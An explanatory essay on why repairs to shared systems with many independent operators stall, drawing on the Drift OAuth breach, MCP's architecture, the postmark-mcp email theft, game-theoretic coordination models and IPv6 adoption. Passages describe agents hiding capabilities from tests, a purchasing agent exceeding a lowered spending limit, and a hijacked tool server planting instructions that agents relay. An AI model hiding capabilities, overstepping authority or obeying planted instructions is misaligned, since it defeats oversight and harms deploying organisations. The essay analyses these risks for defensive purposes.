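# Why failures spread across many independent operators are hard to reverse

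## Failures that no single operator can repair

Many of the technical systems people rely on have no single owner. Thousands of separate networks carry the Internet's traffic, and banks, software companies and public agencies run programs that exchange data with those of other organisations. A fault in such a system may exist in many places at once, and each organisation can fix it only in the part it controls. Such repairs are often slow, even when nobody defends the fault. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks using outside tools, now also form a system with no single owner.

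A data theft in August 2025 illustrates the difficulty. Businesses had connected Drift, an AI chat application sold by Salesloft, to their other software. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program act inside an account on another without the password. Attackers obtained these tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy records from the customer databases that companies keep with Salesforce. BeyondMachines reported the theft in *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations*. According to Field Effect, Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and cut every connection between Drift and Salesforce the next day. Salesforce then disabled its integrations with Salesloft's products.

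After Salesloft had closed the hole it knew about, Google's threat analysts confirmed on 28 August that the attackers also held tokens for Drift Email. According to Wiz, the attackers had used them on 9 August to get into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google revoked those tokens, switched off the integration and began notifying the affected administrators, but it could revoke only keys to its own service. Everyone else had to treat any key stored in or connected to Drift as suspect. Salesloft published a list of the platforms Drift could connect to, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted in *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*. Each customer then had to work out which of those platforms it had connected and replace the keys in every one. A customer that skipped this could remain exposed, however thoroughly Salesloft, Salesforce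 and Google had done their work.

Salesloft, Salesforce, Google and each customer were *operators*, organisations that alone can change their own part of a shared system. Together they formed a *multi-vendor ecosystem*, a system whose parts many independent operators build and run, with no common owner. *Reversal* means bringing the whole system back to an acceptable state, not just repairing one operator's part. Salesloft made its first repair on 20 August, but reversal had to wait for the slowest customer. An acceptable state may fall short of the original one because some damage is permanent. Replacing every key would make the stolen keys useless, but nobody could take back the records the attackers had already copied.

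An intermediary can sometimes act for many operators at once. Salesforce did so when it disabled Drift for all its customers, because their accounts were on its service. It had no such power over the other applications those customers had connected.

### What "everyone wants it fixed" can mean

None of these companies wanted the stolen tokens to keep working. After a shared failure, people often say that everyone wants it fixed, which can mean three things. It may mean only that every operator wants the failure repaired, even if they disagree about how. It may also mean that they all agree on one particular repair, or that each is willing to contribute its share of what the repair requires.

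The problem of identifying AI agents illustrates the gaps between these meanings. A company whose agent deals with another company's agent would like a reliable way to check whom that agent works for. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, that the large vendors may adopt different identity standards or implement the same standard differently. Everyone would then prefer a working identity system, but there would be no agreed repair. The technical components exist as mature standards, but even if the vendors agreed on how to use them, somebody would still have to issue the credentials and vouch for them. Let's Encrypt took on a comparable job for encrypted websites by issuing certificates free and automatically. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents,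 and no party with the standing to convene one or a way to fund it.

In the Drift case, there was quick agreement that the keys should be replaced, but each customer had to do the work separately. An operator's willingness to do such work can also depend on what others do. It may be ready to act if enough others do (a coordination game), or it may hope that others' spending will spare it the expense (free riding).

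If a single owner of the whole system still would not know what to change to fix a fault, the barrier is technical. Reid and colleagues describe one such barrier in testing unfamiliar agents: a single example proves that an agent has a capability, but no test can rule the capability out if the agent has a reason to hide it. Operators would face this limit even if they all agreed with one another.

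Suppose instead that the single owner could make the repair at once, but that some of the present operators earn money from the fault. Those operators have a plain conflict of interest with the rest. Pricing software that learns to keep prices high without any instruction to do so is an example, because the sellers who deploy it profit and their customers pay. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the adoption of algorithmic pricing. (The software there was of an older kind, without language models.)

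A coordination barrier exists when someone knows the repair and every operator would be better off if all of them made it, but they still don't. The framework's example is an emergency stop for failures that spread from one agent platform to another. Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers, software registries roll back bad releases, and security teams have routines for responding to incidents together. But agent platform operators have no forum for combining these measures, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted everyone else's business.

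Real failures mix the three barriers. An operator may gain nothing from a fault and still have interests that conflict with the others', because its share of the repair costs more than the repair is worth to it. Payment from the others could make it willing to take part, which is a reason to ask who bears the cost before concluding that someone is obstructing.

### The layers of an AI agent ecosystem

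Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's language model, which does the planning, from its *harness*, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and its *scaffold*, which gives the model access to particular tools and services. Different companies often supply these parts, and the tools may come from anyone.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in late 2024. Because AI applications and outside services share one protocol, developers don't need to write separate code to connect each application to each service. The AI application, called the *host*, creates *clients* inside itself. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each client communicates with exactly one *server*, a program that wraps an outside service,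 such as a database or a mail system, and offers its functions as tools. When a user asks for last month's invoices, the model chooses a tool, the client passes the request to the server, the server queries the database, and the host returns the result to the model. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers.

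Six kinds of operator can each change something in this arrangement that the others cannot.

| Layer | What it can change alone | What lies beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and the versions it serves | The tools and permissions that a product gives the model |
| Agent product (its vendor) | Harness, approval steps, supported protocol versions | Tool servers that other people write |
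| Protocol steward | The specification and the official kits | Products and servers already in use |
| Tool server (its developer) | The server's code and later releases | The hosts that connect to it, and old copies on users' machines |
| Plugin marketplace | What it lists and distributes | As a rule, copies that users have already installed |
| Deploying organisation | Which agents and tools it uses, their permissions, its own keys | Its suppliers' code and other organisations' agents |

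One company may occupy several layers. Anthropic provides models, sells agent products and created MCP. In December 2025, it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that leaves technical decisions to the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). These maintainers are the *protocol steward*, the body that looks after a shared standard and its reference software. Under MCP's governance rules, core maintainers vote on proposals, and the lead maintainers, currently two people, can veto any decision.

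That authority is considerable, but it covers only a specification and some software libraries. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 host applications with public code on GitHub and found that 81.1% used an official kit. Developers of the other 18.9% had written the client part themselves. A correction to the kits would therefore miss about 325 of these applications, and would reach the others only once their developers adopted the new version. The sample excludes projects with fewer than ten stars on GitHub and provides little evidence about closed-source commercial products.

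The standard also leaves some safety decisions to each application. Only 37.2% of the applications in the study waited for a person's approval before running a tool. If unapproved tool calls turned out to be a serious fault, the steward could require approval in the specification, but the developers of the remaining applications would each have to build the approval step.

The case of postmark-mcp, a server for handling email through the mail service Postmark, showed the limits of the tool-server and marketplace layers. An independent developer published it on npm, a public registry of software packages, then released an update that secretly copied users' emails to the developer's own server. When the security firm Koi got in touch, the developer deleted the package from the registry, but installed copies kept running and copying emails. Postmark had nothing to do with the package, The Stack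 reported, and so could not correct it. Each user had to remove it and change any passwords or keys that had passed through their email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, a Koi researcher estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, a rough figure based on a guess that a fifth of those who downloaded the package were using it.

### What each party can and cannot see

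Being able to change a part is of little use to an operator who cannot tell that it needs changing. Reid and colleagues sort agent deployments into tiers by the minimum set of rules that all agents in a deployment must follow. Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, on terms they have all accepted. In *open environments*, agents interact with unknown parties over public infrastructure, and no central authority sets the rules.

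When agents from different organisations interact, each organisation can read its own logs and check its own agents' settings and permissions, but it cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of the other side's agent. It also cannot tell which model that agent uses unless the shared terms require disclosure. Many organisations are likely to buy from the same few model providers, so one flaw could affect the agents of companies that do not know they share it. The separate logs are not linked by default, so an investigator following a chain of actions may lose track of it when it first crosses from one company to another.

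Under MCP's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This limits what a malicious server can learn, but it also means that an honest developer whose server is faulty may never find out what a wrong answer caused downstream.

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker takes over a popular tool server and hides instructions in its answers. Agents at dozens of organisations read the answers, and some pass the instructions on to other agents in their summaries. The server's operator does not know which agents connect to it, and the organisations that run those agents have no dealings with one another. Each may notice only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request to another service. Nobody could list all the operators who need to act. The case deserves some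 caution as a forecast, because the industry representatives the researchers consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another by design. But attempts to plant hidden instructions do occur, and the framework cites a count of 506 in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents.

An operator that notices a fault cannot always undo it. In another of the framework's examples, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit. The company can correct its access system the same afternoon, but the purchase stands unless the seller agrees to cancel or the marketplace's dispute process rules against it, and both work at human speed.

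The framework's remedies include a shared identity system, logs that each participant signs, and a joint response plan agreed in advance. All of them need many organisations to adopt the same thing, so improving visibility is difficult for the same reason as the repairs it is supposed to help.

Software security has longer experience with part of this problem. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing it. *FLARE-AI* (2026) points to formal procedures for cases with several vendors, and argues that AI especially needs them because one flaw often affects several providers' models. These procedures inform operators of a flaw, but each operator still decides how to respond.

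Suppose the operators have heard about the failure, someone knows how to repair it, and every operator would prefer the repaired state. Under what conditions does the repair spread through the whole system, and under what conditions does it stall partway? Which of these conditions hold among the organisations that build and run AI agents?

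## Why operators who all want a fix may still wait

Suppose ten operators share a system with a fault. All ten know how to fix it and want it fixed, and each would have to spend 4 units of money or effort on its own part of the repair. Whether any of them starts depends on who benefits when one operator acts. That also determines whether they face a coordination game, free riding or a weakest-link problem, and a remedy for one of these may do nothing for another.

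### One repair, three problems

Some repairs, such as a secure way of exchanging messages, work only between operators that have both adopted them. Suppose adopting such a repair costs each of ten operators 4, and each adopter gains 1 for every other adopter, while non-adopters gain nothing. If all ten adopt, each gains 9 and ends up 5 better off. Full adoption and no adoption are both stable, because an operator would lose 4 by adopting alone and give up 5 by being the only one to stay out. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no operator can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In this *coordination game*, an operator breaks even by adopting if four others adopt and comes out ahead if at least five do.

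Other repairs help every operator, including those that don't make them. An operator that stops its machines from sending out junk traffic, for example, spares all the others. Suppose each repair costs its adopter 4 and gives each of the ten operators, including the adopter, a benefit of 1. Adopting then leaves an operator 3 worse off than holding back, however many others adopt. If all ten adopted, each would receive 10 and come out 6 ahead, but an operator that held back while the other nine adopted would receive 9 and spend nothing. This is *free riding*, and confidence in the others doesn't prevent it, because an operator has the same reason to hold back whether it is certain that all nine others will adopt or that none will.

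In a *weakest-link problem*, the result depends on the least prepared participant. If attackers can enter a shared system through any operator, securing nine operators out of ten achieves nothing. Suppose the fix costs each operator 4 and brings it a gain of 10, but only once every operator has finished. Even operators who all intend to finish may run late. If each has a 0.95 probability of finishing on time, independently of the others, all ten do so about 60% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). A hundred operators would all finish on time less than 1% of the time. With ten operators, the expected gain of about 6 still exceeds the cost. With eighteen, it falls just below 4, so a careful operator would not begin, even though each of its partners is 95% reliable.

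| Net result for one operator | It adopts alone | All ten adopt | It stays out while nine adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | −4 | 5 | 0 |
| Free riding | −3 | 6 | 9 |
| Weakest link | −4 | 6 | 0 |

### Promises that bind only if enough others make them

An *assurance contract* is a promise to act that binds only if enough others make it too. If the contract takes effect at six signatures, an operator in the coordination game risks nothing by signing. With fewer than six signatures, nobody is bound. With six or more, each signer has at least five fellow adopters and ends at least 1 ahead. The remaining operators then gain by adopting too, since a seventh adopter would join six others and net 2. Operators still need prompting to sign, because a single signature changes nothing and an operator loses nothing by ignoring the contract.

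The same contract only partly solves the problem when operators can free-ride. If five have signed, a sixth signature brings the contract into force and leaves the signer with 2 instead of 0, so the sixth operator signs. A seventh would give up 4 to raise its own benefit from 6 to 7, leaving it with 3 instead of 6. Exactly six therefore sign, and the four outsiders each end up with three times as much as a signer. Every operator would rather be an outsider, so all ten have a reason to delay and hope that six others sign. A contract that required all ten signatures would prevent free-riding, because each operator would have to choose between 6 and nothing. But a single operator that refused or never replied could then void the deal for everyone.

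For a weakest-link repair, the contract has to require all ten operators, but signing it doesn't ensure that they finish on time. Helping the least prepared operator does more. If that operator has a 50% chance of finishing on time and the other nine each have a 95% chance, the chance that all ten do is 32%. Making the other nine perfectly reliable would raise that to 50%, while bringing the least prepared operator up to 95% would raise it to 60%.

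### A chain with a missing link

So far, every operator has had the same costs and benefits. In practice, repairs cost some operators less than others, so operators differ in their *adoption threshold*, the number of others who must have acted before an operator gains by acting. In the coordination game above, every operator's threshold is five. An operator whose repair cost only 1.5 would have a threshold of two.

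Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out what happens when people have different thresholds, meaning the number of others who must act before they will. The paper uses the example of a crowd that might riot, but Granovetter meant the model to apply also to strikes, migration and the spread of inventions. In a crowd of 100 people, one has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radical and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although the only difference between them is a one-point change in one person's threshold.

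In the example, let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group that has acted by step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then *r*(*t*+1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. The outcome depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, so the average can mislead. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people end up acting, but just above that value, nearly all 100 do.

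Chance alone can produce the same large difference in outcomes. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, just over half will end with nobody or only one person acting.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, questioned the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. They let simulated group members occasionally join too early, hold back or drop out, with an average error rate of 3%. When members of 100-person groups at Granovetter's critical spread followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the chains reached nearly everyone. With the errors, all of them did within about 25 rounds, and groups of 1,000 needed about ten. Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before. Operators seldom spend serious money by accident, but a pilot project or one enthusiastic engineer can also lead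 an operator to join early. A repair that hundreds of operators must make may therefore get past a gap in thresholds that would stop it among a handful of large vendors.

### What each operator knows about the others

The economists Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of sharing a standard could trap an industry in an inferior one when a better one was available. They found that this could not happen with identical preferences and complete information. The coordination game shows why, if the ten operators decide in turn and each sees the earlier choices. The tenth will adopt if the other nine have, because it gains 5. The ninth can work this out, so it will adopt if the first eight have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier operator, back to the first, which can spend its 4 knowing that the rest will follow.

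When firms are unsure of one another's preferences, the industry can get stuck, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". Suppose two operators each privately favour a change that would leave them both 2 ahead if both adopted it, but would leave an operator 4 behind if it adopted alone. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other also favours the change. Going first then brings an average loss of 0.4 (a 60% chance of gaining 2, less a 40% chance of losing 4), so neither starts, even though each would follow the other at once. An honest conversation would solve this problem, and Farrell and Saloner also consider how far communication can help in general. Talk alone cannot solve free riding, where adopting is a loss whatever the others intend.

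*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) adds the effect of an old standard that already has many users. If the move to a new one must be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the harm from being incompatible with everyone else. Their delay may be reasonable for them but bad for the industry. A slow repair is not always too slow, however. A successful new standard strands the users of the old one, and the industry may switch too readily when those who switch do not bear that harm.

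### The stag hunt and ways to start it

*Architectural innovation* (Avramopoulos, 2012) examines how networks at the Internet's core choose whether to adopt a better protocol. Its leading example is a secure version of BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes. The paper models the choice as a stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau. Each hunter can catch a hare alone or join the others in hunting a stag, which is worth far more but which nobody can catch alone. The hare is the existing protocol and the stag is the better one. In the simplest version of the model, an adopter gains only if every other player adopts, and otherwise loses its investment. The players may be only some of the Internet's operators, a group just large enough that everyone else gains by following once it has adopted.

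Avramopoulos argues that hunters who all prefer stag may still settle for hare because they doubt the others and dislike risk. In the ten-operator coordination game, an operator that gives each of the other nine an even chance of adopting has an expected gain of 0.5 if it adopts, but also a one-in-four chance of a loss. A cautious operator may decline that bet, and every earlier protocol that failed to spread gives it another reason to doubt its peers.

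This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, individuals tended to prefer a certain outcome to an uncertain one that was better on average. A company with a budget committee may choose differently.

*Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) proposes insurance as one of two mechanisms for starting adoption. If an operator buys a policy and adopts but too few others do, the insurer repays slightly more than the operator's costs. Buying a policy is then better than doing nothing, whatever the others choose. Once it is clear that every operator will either buy a policy or adopt without one, each does better to adopt without paying the premium, so in theory everyone adopts and nobody buys a policy. *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) draws the general lesson that the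 possibility of a commitment can be enough. The insurer must still have the money. It would have to pay out on some weakest-link repairs, because with ten operators that are each 95% reliable, at least one misses the date about two times in five. Where operators can free-ride, insurance against a failed launch does not help, because an operator does even better by staying out of a successful launch than by joining it.

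The other mechanism is a vote that binds operators only if all of them vote to adopt. Any operator that then fails to adopt pays a penalty at least as large as the cost of adopting. Avramopoulos compares this assurance contract to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which collects pledges only if a project reaches its target. Avramopoulos concedes that unanimity is unrealistic among thousands of networks and suggests that a large enough subset would do.

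Both mechanisms need someone who can measure what adoption costs, check afterwards who adopted, and enforce the promises. For enforcement, Avramopoulos suggests contract law or having service providers slow the traffic of those who break their promises. This would be hard to set up in a system with no common owner. Avramopoulos doesn't expect regulation to be easier, because engineers would have to persuade lawmakers in many countries, who would then have a harder coordination problem of their own.

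In *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services*, Weber, Guérin and de Oliveira examine the cheaper approach of packaging two technologies together so that the pair attracts more early adopters than either would alone. They caution that it is hard to predict when bundling will help both technologies.

Engineers often try to avoid the stag hunt by designing for *incremental deployability*, which means that a change benefits each operator as soon as that operator adopts it, however few others have. Replacing a stolen key after the Drift breach had this property, because it made a customer safer the same day whatever other customers did. None of the three ten-operator repairs has it. The 2016 paper also gives a looser, formal definition, under which one state of a system is incrementally deployable against another if a series of single moves leads from the second to the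 first and each move benefits the operator that makes it. Granovetter's crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 meets the looser definition, although almost everyone in it would lose by going first.

A change that rewards early adopters may still fail to spread. TCP, a protocol that carries much of the Internet's traffic, makes senders slow down when a link is congested. In an example from the 2012 paper, two senders share a link with a capacity of 100. If both slow down, each gets 50. If only one slows down, it gets 10 and the other gets 90. If neither slows down, the link clogs and each gets 15. A sender that breaks the rule gains immediately, yet the rule has lasted for decades. Avramopoulos infers that senders look ahead and expect others to retaliate. A change can also spread without rewarding early adopters. According to the 2016 paper, Facebook drew users away from MySpace even though its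 first members had few people to talk to there.

### Whom to convert first

A government or industry body with limited funds could pay a few operators to go first and let the rest follow. Goldberg and Liu (2018), in *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, looked for the smallest group of early adopters that would eventually lead a whole network to adopt. In their model, an operator considers the size of the connected block of adopters it would join, whereas in Granovetter's basic model everyone reacts to the total number who have acted. Technologies such as secure BGP need an unbroken path of adopters between two parties, so twenty adopters scattered among non-adopters may not benefit from each other's adoption.

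Finding the smallest group exactly is very hard for a large network. Goldberg and Liu devised a method that runs in reasonable time and proved a limit on how much larger its group can be than the smallest one. The limit grows with the number of steps between the most distant operators, the number of different thresholds, and the logarithm of the number of operators. They also proved that the best plan that spreads outward as a single connected block needs at most twice as many recruits as the best plan overall.

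One plan is to recruit the best-connected operator, let adoption spread as far as it will, then recruit the best-connected one that remains. On artificial networks of 200 operators, this took nearly twice as many recruits as the plans found by an optimisation program, averaging 11.8 against 6.45 in one set of tests and 41.75 against 23.45 in another. Ranking operators by their connections multiplied by their threshold worked better, but still took about 40% more recruits than the program's plans. It probably worked better because well-connected operators with low thresholds would soon have joined unpaid, so the money is better spent on well-connected operators that are reluctant.

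Applying this requires knowing the operators' thresholds. Goldberg and Liu acknowledge that operators treat such information as a business secret, and that many of them are in distant and possibly uncooperative countries. In their tests, they assigned the thresholds at random. Their result is a good reason to distrust the habit of starting with the largest operators, but an authority can't use it to decide which operators to choose instead.

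### Where the models fit badly

All these models treat the cost of acting as fixed, but in practice early adopters of a repair often pay more than later ones, who can use better tools and learn from others' mistakes. If an operator would gain 1 this year by acting now but save 2 by waiting for a cheaper tool, it is better off waiting, even if it is sure the others will act. If every operator waits, there may not be enough demand to make the tool cheaper.

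Granovetter also assumed rational actors with complete information. People in a square can see how many windows are broken, but operators often cannot tell who has made a repair, and the companies that run AI agents may not even know which others share their fault. An operator that cannot tell how many others have made the repair may keep waiting long after that number has passed the threshold at which it would act.

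An operator may also wait because it cares how it does compared with its competitors. Avramopoulos quotes networking researchers who called the need for consensus "doubly damning" because agreement is hard to reach and a change that all providers make together gives none of them an advantage.

The models also assume that operators agree on the repair. Suppose that the ten operators in the coordination game split evenly between two incompatible fixes. Each then has four partners, which is just enough to cover its cost of 4, so none is better off. The two groups won't easily merge, because an operator that changed sides would incur another cost of 4 to gain one extra partner. An assurance contract can't settle the dispute, because the operators would first have to agree on which fix it would require.

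Finally, some operators make no decision, either because they have not heard of the fault or because they know the repair would be worthwhile but have nobody free to do it. A model can represent them as operators with very high thresholds or costs, but that obscures the fact that they may only need a phone call or a borrowed engineer. How much they matter depends on the kind of repair. If two of the ten never act in the coordination game, the other eight still end 3 ahead. When operators can free-ride, a contract that takes effect once six sign can still work without those two, while one that needs all ten signatures fails. In the weakest-link case, a single operator who never acts deprives the other nine of any benefit.

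## IPv6: replacing the Internet's addresses one network at a time

Every packet of data on the Internet carries the numerical addresses of the machine that sent it and the machine it is going to. Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4), which dates from the early 1980s, uses 32 binary digits for each address. That allows 4,294,967,296 possible addresses (Huston, 2012, *IPv6*), or roughly one for every two people now alive. Geoff Huston is chief scientist at APNIC, the registry that distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

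Engineers saw the shortage coming by 1990, when the Internet was doubling in size every year. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, first delayed it by handing out addresses in blocks closer to the size each network needed. It then designed a successor, IPv6, and published the first complete specification in December 1998. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024), an essay by Huston, describes the result as IPv4 with bigger addresses. An IPv6 address has 128 binary digits, enough for every device to have its own, but the new protocol was no faster, more versatile or more secure than the old one. Its main benefit was to prevent a future shortage.

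### Running two protocols at once

An IPv4 packet has no room for IPv6's 128-bit addresses, so a machine that knows only IPv4 can't address a packet to a machine that has only an IPv6 address. It can't read that machine's packets either. A January 1995 description of the leading design promised that it would work with existing IPv4 equipment. But nobody found a way to make the two address formats work together, and the designers gave up that goal (Kuerbis and Mueller, *The Hidden Standards War*, 2019).

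The Internet's forerunner switched every machine to a new protocol on the same day in 1983. IPv6 was meant to replace IPv4 gradually. Each network would run both protocols, an arrangement known as *dual stack*, until all networks had IPv6 and could switch IPv4 off.

An Internet access provider typically starts by obtaining a block of IPv6 addresses, which costs almost nothing. It then replaces or upgrades the routers that can't handle IPv6 and trains its engineers. It also writes firewall rules and other settings for IPv6, which it has to maintain alongside those for IPv4. Finally, it has to find out what the change breaks. At one conference where the Wi-Fi ran only IPv6, Microsoft staff found that 99% of attendees couldn't connect to their corporate networks.

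A provider that has deployed IPv6 still can't turn off IPv4, because some sites and devices its customers need to reach have no IPv6. Under plain dual stack, it also needs as many IPv4 addresses as before, since every machine has an address of each kind. The savings come only when nearly everyone else has IPv6 and the provider can shut down IPv4. Until that point, which Kuerbis and Mueller call the "end game", the adopters pay the whole cost of keeping the two systems compatible. A network that ignores IPv6 pays none of that cost and loses almost nothing, because the adopters still run IPv4.

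An operator therefore gains very little by moving early. In the ten-operator coordination game, the risk was that too few others would follow. An IPv6 adopter also faces the risk that, even if most of the Internet follows, the networks that stay behind can force everyone to keep IPv4. This makes switching off IPv4 close to a weakest-link problem, although adopting IPv6 can benefit an operator before everyone has it.

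Different kinds of operator also waited for one another. According to Huston's essay, application developers saw no point in supporting IPv6 until operating systems did, operating-system makers saw no point until access providers carried it, and access providers saw no point until applications used it. The operating-system makers eventually moved first, but many IPv6-capable machines were still on IPv4 networks. Engineers tried to connect them by wrapping IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones. One automatic method, 6to4, failed in 20 to 30% of connections, and another, Teredo, failed in about 40%. Connections that worked were slower than plain IPv4, and people partly blamed IPv6 itself. In 2012, more than thirteen years after the specification, about 0.5% of users had IPv6.

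### A repair that needed nobody else

Meanwhile, operators had found a way to share addresses. With *network address translation* (NAT), a home router has one public IPv4 address and gives each laptop and phone a private address that works only on the home network. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the private address on the packet with its own public one. It also picks a port number, a 16-bit number sent with the address, and records which device it stands for. When the reply arrives at that port, the router looks up the record and passes the packet to the laptop.

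With *carrier-grade NAT*, an access provider does the same inside its own network, so that many households or phones share one public address. A very large number of websites can also share one address, because a browser now names the site it wants when it opens an encrypted connection. APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026) estimates that this sharing lets about 30 billion connected devices use 3 billion public addresses.

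Unlike IPv6, NAT eased an operator's address shortage as soon as the operator installed it, whether or not other networks did the same. In 1994, an engineer at the technology company BBN warned the IETF that the new protocol might not offer enough to compete with IPv4 and address translation. The IETF disliked NAT and resisted writing standards for it, apparently for fear of making it respectable. Manufacturers built it anyway, each in its own way, so some application developers now have to write code that detects which kind of NAT is in use.

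NAT causes problems, many of them for people other than the operator that installs it. A device behind a NAT can open a connection but can't receive an unexpected one, so two users' devices usually need a go-between to connect. Website owners have trouble too, as one reader pointed out in reply to Huston's essay, because heavy traffic from one address may come from a malicious bot or from many ordinary customers who share it. Those customers may be blocked or have to solve puzzles to prove they are human.

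Operators that needed more addresses could also buy them. The central pool ran out at the start of 2011, but many early holders had far more than they used. Registries have since recorded transfers of about 342 million addresses, or 9% of all those allocated, although this total counts some blocks more than once. According to APNIC, the price of an address rose from just under $10 before 2016 to between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021, then fell to an average of about $22 by January 2026. Amazon had been the largest buyer, and the price slumped once the big data-centre companies had stocked up. By the middle of 2026 the price was rising again, with record trading, according to CircleID's *June IPv4 Trends*.

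High prices for IPv4 addresses ought to push operators towards IPv6, and Kuerbis and Mueller expected prices to climb as the unused addresses sold. But they also saw that IPv6 adoption could weaken this pressure. Browsers and many other applications use IPv6 when both protocols are available, so a network that adopts it sends less IPv4 traffic and eventually needs fewer IPv4 addresses. It can then sell the surplus to networks that have not moved. Each new adopter therefore makes it a little easier for others to stay with IPv4, as well as strengthening the case for the next adopter as in the coordination game.

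### Which networks gain by moving

In a study for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the Internet's names and numbers, Kuerbis and Mueller asked why any network adopted IPv6 given these incentives. They concluded that the reason was growth. A network that expands on IPv4 alone has to pay for more IPv4 addresses and for equipment to share them. A network that expands with IPv6 pays for the initial deployment and for staying compatible with IPv4, but its new addresses are almost free. Which option is cheaper depends on the network, but one that isn't growing doesn't need more addresses or sharing equipment, so it has no reason to pay for IPv6.

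T-Mobile USA added nearly 42 million subscribers between 2012 and 2018. It built a network that carried only IPv6, instead of running dual stack, and put translators at both ends, a technique called 464XLAT. If an old application produces an IPv4 packet, software on the phone converts it to IPv6, and a translator at the edge of T-Mobile's network converts it back for an IPv4 website. Traffic to an IPv6 website needs no translation. A handful of large content companies had switched on IPv6 in 2012, and they accounted for 60 to 70% of T-Mobile's traffic. The company estimated that moving its subscribers would halve its NAT costs.

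In early 2017, T-Mobile twice tried to make its iPhone service IPv6-only and twice reversed the change after large customers complained that they couldn't reach some websites. It succeeded by that spring.

In Granovetter's model, T-Mobile had a low adoption threshold, because it needed only a few large content companies to support IPv6 for the move to be worthwhile. Most networks have a higher threshold. Kuerbis and Mueller modelled a company network with 10,000 users and 2% growth a year, and found that IPv6 would not reduce its need for IPv4 addresses enough to justify the expense. Even a large mobile network growing by 15% a year would need more and more IPv4 addresses for about ten years, until roughly 74% of its traffic used IPv6.

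Kuerbis and Mueller also examined APNIC's measurements for 215 countries and territories from 2015 to 2017. In 169 of them, no more than about 5% of users ever had IPv6. Adoption was rising in 26 and had stalled in 18, including Austria at 8% and Belgium at 59%. In a single country, one of the four largest networks might be at 80% and another at zero. Adopters evidently put little pressure on their rivals, and Kuerbis and Mueller concluded that IPv6 is not a coordination game until the very end.

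That conclusion goes too far. By their own account, an adopter's costs fall as more of its traffic goes to others that have IPv6, and T-Mobile's decision rested partly on what the content companies had already done. Other operators' choices therefore affect how much an adopter gains, though they don't make things harder for a network that stays out.

The study found more IPv6 in countries with higher incomes, and somewhat more in those with more competitors in the market. It overstates the link with income, since a correlation of 0.499 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in adoption, rather than the nearly half it reports. Income has also become a poor guide to adoption since then. India, for example, is now far ahead of Italy.

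### What the 2026 figures count

On 28 March 2026, 50.10% of Google's users reached its services over IPv6, the first time the share had passed half, as Ford (2026) reported in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*. Other measures were lower. APNIC's own figure was 42% in late April, according to its *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026). ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends* gives 40.1% for Cloudflare, a company that delivers web content for many sites. The share was only 8% at AMS-IX, an Amsterdam exchange where networks hand traffic to one another, according to *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption*, a June presentation by Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann (2026).

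| Measure | IPv6 share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | Users who reach Google's services over IPv6 |
| APNIC | 42% | Users whose connection can fetch a test item over IPv6, weighted by each country's Internet population |
| Cloudflare | About 40% | Requests for content that is available over both protocols |
| AMS-IX | 8% | All traffic that crosses one exchange |

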